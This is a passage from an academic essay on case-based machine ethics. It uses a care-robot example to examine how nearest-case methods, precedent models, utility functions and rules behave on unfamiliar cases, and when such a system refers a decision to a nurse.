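A Voronoi division assigns every point to a cell, and the outer cells extend without limit, so even a case far from every paradigm gets a verdict. Lokhorst quotes Peterson's statement that similarity to nearby paradigms determines what is right or wrong "in each and every case". Nosofsky's exemplar rule has a similar problem. It divides the similarity for one verdict by the total, so the percentages add up to 100 however small the total is. The patient at (1.0, 1.0) gets an ordinary-looking 40% for "respect", even though the total similarity to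 A and B is only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for N. A designer could have the robot report the total similarity next to the percentage.

The committee can repair this by adding a settled case. If it settles C, the lucid patient at (0.9, 0.95) who refuses a life-saving drug, with the verdict "respect", the new patient is only 0.11 from C and the robot respects the refusal. But C also determines the verdict for the unsettled cases around it, so the share of possible score pairs for which the robot respects the refusal rises from 46% to 58%. B and C have the same harm score, so the border between them lies halfway between their competence scores of 0.2 and 0.95. For a drug as vital as theirs, the robot now respects any refusal by a patient who scores above 0.575 for competence, even though the committee never discussed a patient at 0.6. It would have to settle another case between B and C to mark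 where the right to refuse stops.

A distance cut-off can stop the robot from acting on a poor match, though it supplies no verdict. With a cut-off of 0.6, the robot still decides N and refers the patient at (1.0, 1.0). In all, it refers about 16% of possible patients, mostly very competent patients refusing vital drugs and very confused patients refusing trivial drugs. With a cut-off of 0.5, it refers a third of possible patients, including N. The geometry gives no reason to prefer either cut-off. On the maps drawn from Peterson's students' ratings, a cut-off would also depend on large distances, which were the least accurate.

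### How much one precedent settles

Precedential constraint has the opposite problem of leaving most situations open. The care robot's ten factors allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. In the precedent P, the committee respected the refusal of a patient with factors r1, r2, r3, e1 and e2. Under the result model, P settles any situation that contains r1, r2 and r3 but none of e3, e4 and e5. The other four factors can vary, so P settles 2⁴ = 16 situations, or 1.6%. Under the reason model, only r1 has to be present, with e3, e4 and e5 still absent. Six factors can then vary, so P settles 2⁶ = 64 situations, or 6.3%. If the committee then escalates M because of the sedative, the totals rise to 48 under the result model and 192 under the reason model.

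Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, mark open situations with a question mark, meaning that the judge may develop the law in either direction. A care robot lacks a judge's authority to do this, so an open situation leaves it without guidance.

How large the gap is depends heavily on which cases the committee has settled:

| Settled case, with the verdict "respect" | Result model | Reason model (reason: r1) |
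|---|---|---|
| All five factors for respect, none against | 1 | 16 |
| P: three for, two against | 16 | 64 |
| r1 alone, against all five for escalating | 512 | 512 |

Casuists want paradigms like the first case, because nobody could doubt its verdict. Under the result model, however, that verdict settles no other situation. The third case settles half of all situations, but people would argue about its verdict, and a mistake in it would carry over to all of them.

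van Woerkom and colleagues found an extreme example in 5,873 records of American offenders, which they treated as precedents for whether a person would reoffend. One record was of a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. She was such an unlikely reoffender that her record forced the same outcome for 4,969 people. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend forced the opposite outcome for 4,036. Only 8% of the records were consistent with the rest. These were facts about what people did, which there was no reason to expect would follow precedent. But one bad verdict on a hard moral case would have the same reach.

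### How coverage grows

In the result model, a new precedent never reopens a situation that earlier ones settled, although it can contradict them. The number of precedents needed to settle every situation depends on how simple the right verdicts are. If the patient's ability to explain the choice decided every case, two well-chosen precedents would settle all 1,024 situations. If respecting the choice were right whenever at least as many factors favoured it as opposed it, the committee would need 462 precedents.

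Real law can be closer to the simple end. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage they have caused, using ten yes-or-no features, which also give 1,024 situations. Just 18 cases settled all of them. About 1.4% of the cases conflicted with others, probably because breaking a statute can count for or against liability depending on another feature. The researchers could pick out the 18 because they already knew the legal answer in every situation, whereas an ethics committee would have to find such cases without knowing the other answers.

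Some collections of precedents can never settle every possible case. If precedents classify people's risk of reoffending by age and number of earlier offences, none of them settles the case of someone who is older than anyone judged high-risk and has more offences than anyone judged low-risk. Such a person is always possible if both scales are unlimited. Van Woerkom and colleagues could close this gap in one of their data sets by merging all ages above 100 and adding a single case.

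A settled situation can also be unfamiliar in a way the count doesn't measure, because factors that each favour one side may together favour the other. In an example that van Woerkom and colleagues repeat, rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go.

### Many dimensions

Adding scales to describe cases in more detail puts the cases farther apart. With two scales, 25 well-spaced settled cases put every patient within 0.1 of one of them on both scales. With ten scales, this requires 5¹⁰ cases, or about 9.8 million. Distances also become more alike. Between random points, they typically vary by about 48% of their average with two scales but only 6% with 100, so the nearest case is hardly nearer than the others. Each precedent also applies to fewer new cases. If scores are random, the chance that a new case is at least as strong as a given precedent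 on every scale is one in four with two scales and about one in a thousand with ten.

Actual cases are less scattered than random points because their features tend to occur together. Copying the most similar precedent still worked well for the Dutch decisions on fitness to drive, despite their 123 dimensions. The problem is worst for cases with unusual combinations of features, where a designer most needs a warning.

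### Utility functions and rules beyond the settled cases

A utility function ranks every option that its inputs can describe, including options its designers never thought about. For the patient at (1.0, 1.0), harm minus competence is 0, so the care robot respects the refusal, but only because the designer weighted the two equally. With a weight on competence just below 1, the robot escalates. Both weights fit settled cases A and B, so these cases do not determine what the robot should do for this patient. Like the Voronoi map, the function gives an answer without any sign that it is extrapolating.

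Rules more often make it clear when they don't settle a situation. Suppose the robot has two rules, "respect any competent patient's refusal" and "call the nurse if refusing could be fatal". They conflict for the patient at (1.0, 1.0), and neither applies to a confused patient who refuses a vitamin pill. A programmer can detect both problems and have the robot ask for help. But designers usually add a ranking for conflicts and a default for gaps so that the program always returns something, which removes the warning that the rules didn't settle the situation.

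### A feature that nobody listed

All these checks use only the features in the description. For centuries, doctors recognized death by the end of heartbeat and breathing. They did not need to record the state of the brain separately, because a brain without circulation soon dies. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilators began to keep some patients breathing, with their hearts still beating, after their brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors had to decide whether they could switch off the ventilator, and later whether they could take these patients' organs for transplant.

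Such a patient is almost identical, on the old features, to any other unconscious patient on a ventilator. A nearest-case method would therefore continue treatment, and no distance cut-off would flag the case. The result model would also require treatment if any precedent required it for a patient with those features. The rule "a person is dead when heartbeat and breathing have stopped" would also give a clear answer. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that permanent loss of brain function should count as death, and many countries later adopted some version of this. Tallmon's casuist now uses the brain-dead patient, a case that once had no precedent, as the paradigm for judging other cases of withdrawing life support.

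The formal methods work fairly well once somebody names the missing feature. A new scale from 0 to 1 for that feature can put the new patient a full unit away from every earlier case, which a cut-off on distance will detect. If the care robot's designers add an eleventh factor in favour of escalating, the number of situations doubles to 2,048. P still settles 16 of them under the result model. None of those 16 contains the new factor, so every patient who has it is open to fresh judgment.

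Noticing the feature is harder. The doctors could see that something was different because they were not limited to a fixed list. The care robot's record could include a space for anything unusual, and any entry there could trigger a referral, but this would catch only what a nurse or relative thought worth writing down.

### Asking a person

Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, use the result model to help people identify fraudulent web shops. Their method returns "undecided" when no precedent applies, and it also handles cases in which some facts haven't been checked. If the result would be the same however the unchecked facts turned out, further investigation is pointless. Otherwise, the method identifies which facts are worth checking.

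The care robot could do the same. Suppose a patient has factors r1, r2, r3 and e1, and nobody knows whether the patient has memory trouble (e2). P requires respect either way, so the robot doesn't need to order a memory test. If instead the robot doesn't know whether the patient has just started a sedative (e3), it should check the drug chart, because P settles the case only if there is no sedative. When all the facts are known and the case is still undecided, the robot needs a person's judgment.

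With P as its only precedent, the robot would have to ask a nurse about 98% of situations under the result model, and nurses who get that many requests would probably stop reading them carefully. For the patient at (1.0, 1.0), asking and escalating also bring the same nurse to the bedside, but a robot that is asking should let the refusal stand while it waits and tell the nurse that no settled case applies.

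Language models that retrieve precedents need a similar option, because some stored case is always the closest, even when none is close. If the model's rejections are reliable, Chen and Zhang's method would do better to end by referring the question to a person than by following a precedent the model has rejected. The review by Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers have rarely tested whether models can tell when they need more information about a moral case. A simple test would be to remove every precedent on one subject, such as confidentiality, then ask about that subject and check whether the model rejects the precedents that remain.

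### Adding cases where coverage is thin

A program can search for situations that no precedent settles. The method of van Woerkom and colleagues finds one, obtains a verdict on it, adds the case to the collection and searches again. They tried it on a fictional welfare benefit, for which 96,348 cases had left some situations unsettled. It produced a complete and consistent collection in which 19 cases were enough to settle every situation. Designers can therefore tell when to stop adding cases, though the collection is complete only for the features they have listed. Feng and colleagues had no such stopping point for their repository.

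A formula supplied the verdicts in that experiment, but an ethics committee would have to discuss each case, and an automatic search selects cases without regard to their importance. For example, on the care robot's two scales, the point furthest from both A and B is (0, 0), which represents a completely confused patient refusing something of no importance. It would make more sense to start with gaps that contain common situations or where a mistake would do serious harm. Some gaps exist because people disagree, and a committee's vote on such a case does not necessarily settle it.

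### Falling back on a default, a principle or expected utility

Sometimes nobody is available to ask. In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, Peters, Bex and Prakken regard the failure to justify either verdict as useful information, but they also list three defaults for when a decision is necessary. The first is the verdict whose worst consequences are more acceptable. The second is a default set by experts, such as the presumption of innocence. The third, which they used in their 2026 experiments, is the more common verdict.

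The third default suits prediction better than ethics. In one of their data sets, 6,639 of 7,000 terrorist incidents were not suicide attacks, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 94.8% of the time. But an unfamiliar patient is by definition unlike the majority. An expert default is easier to defend. In England, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make their own decisions unless someone establishes that they cannot. A robot with that default would respect the refusal at (1.0, 1.0).

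A principle such as "competent patients may refuse treatment" gives the same answer there and also provides a reason for it. Expected utility, unlike a fixed default, can account for how likely each outcome is. But the designers then have to write the utility function that the case-based method was meant to avoid, and the robot will use that function mainly on patients for whom nobody has checked its verdicts.

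Any hybrid also has a cut-off where one method takes over from another. Suppose the robot copies the nearest case up to a distance of 0.6 and otherwise follows the principle, counting patients as competent if they score 0.75 or higher. Two patients refuse a life-saving drug, one with a competence of 0.79 and the other with 0.80. The robot calls the nurse for the first, who is just within 0.6 of B, but respects the refusal of the second, who is just outside. The designers could avoid this by checking the principle on both sides of the cut-off and referring any patient for whom it conflicts with the nearest case. Nurses would then get more questions, including some about patients whom the settled cases had seemed to cover.
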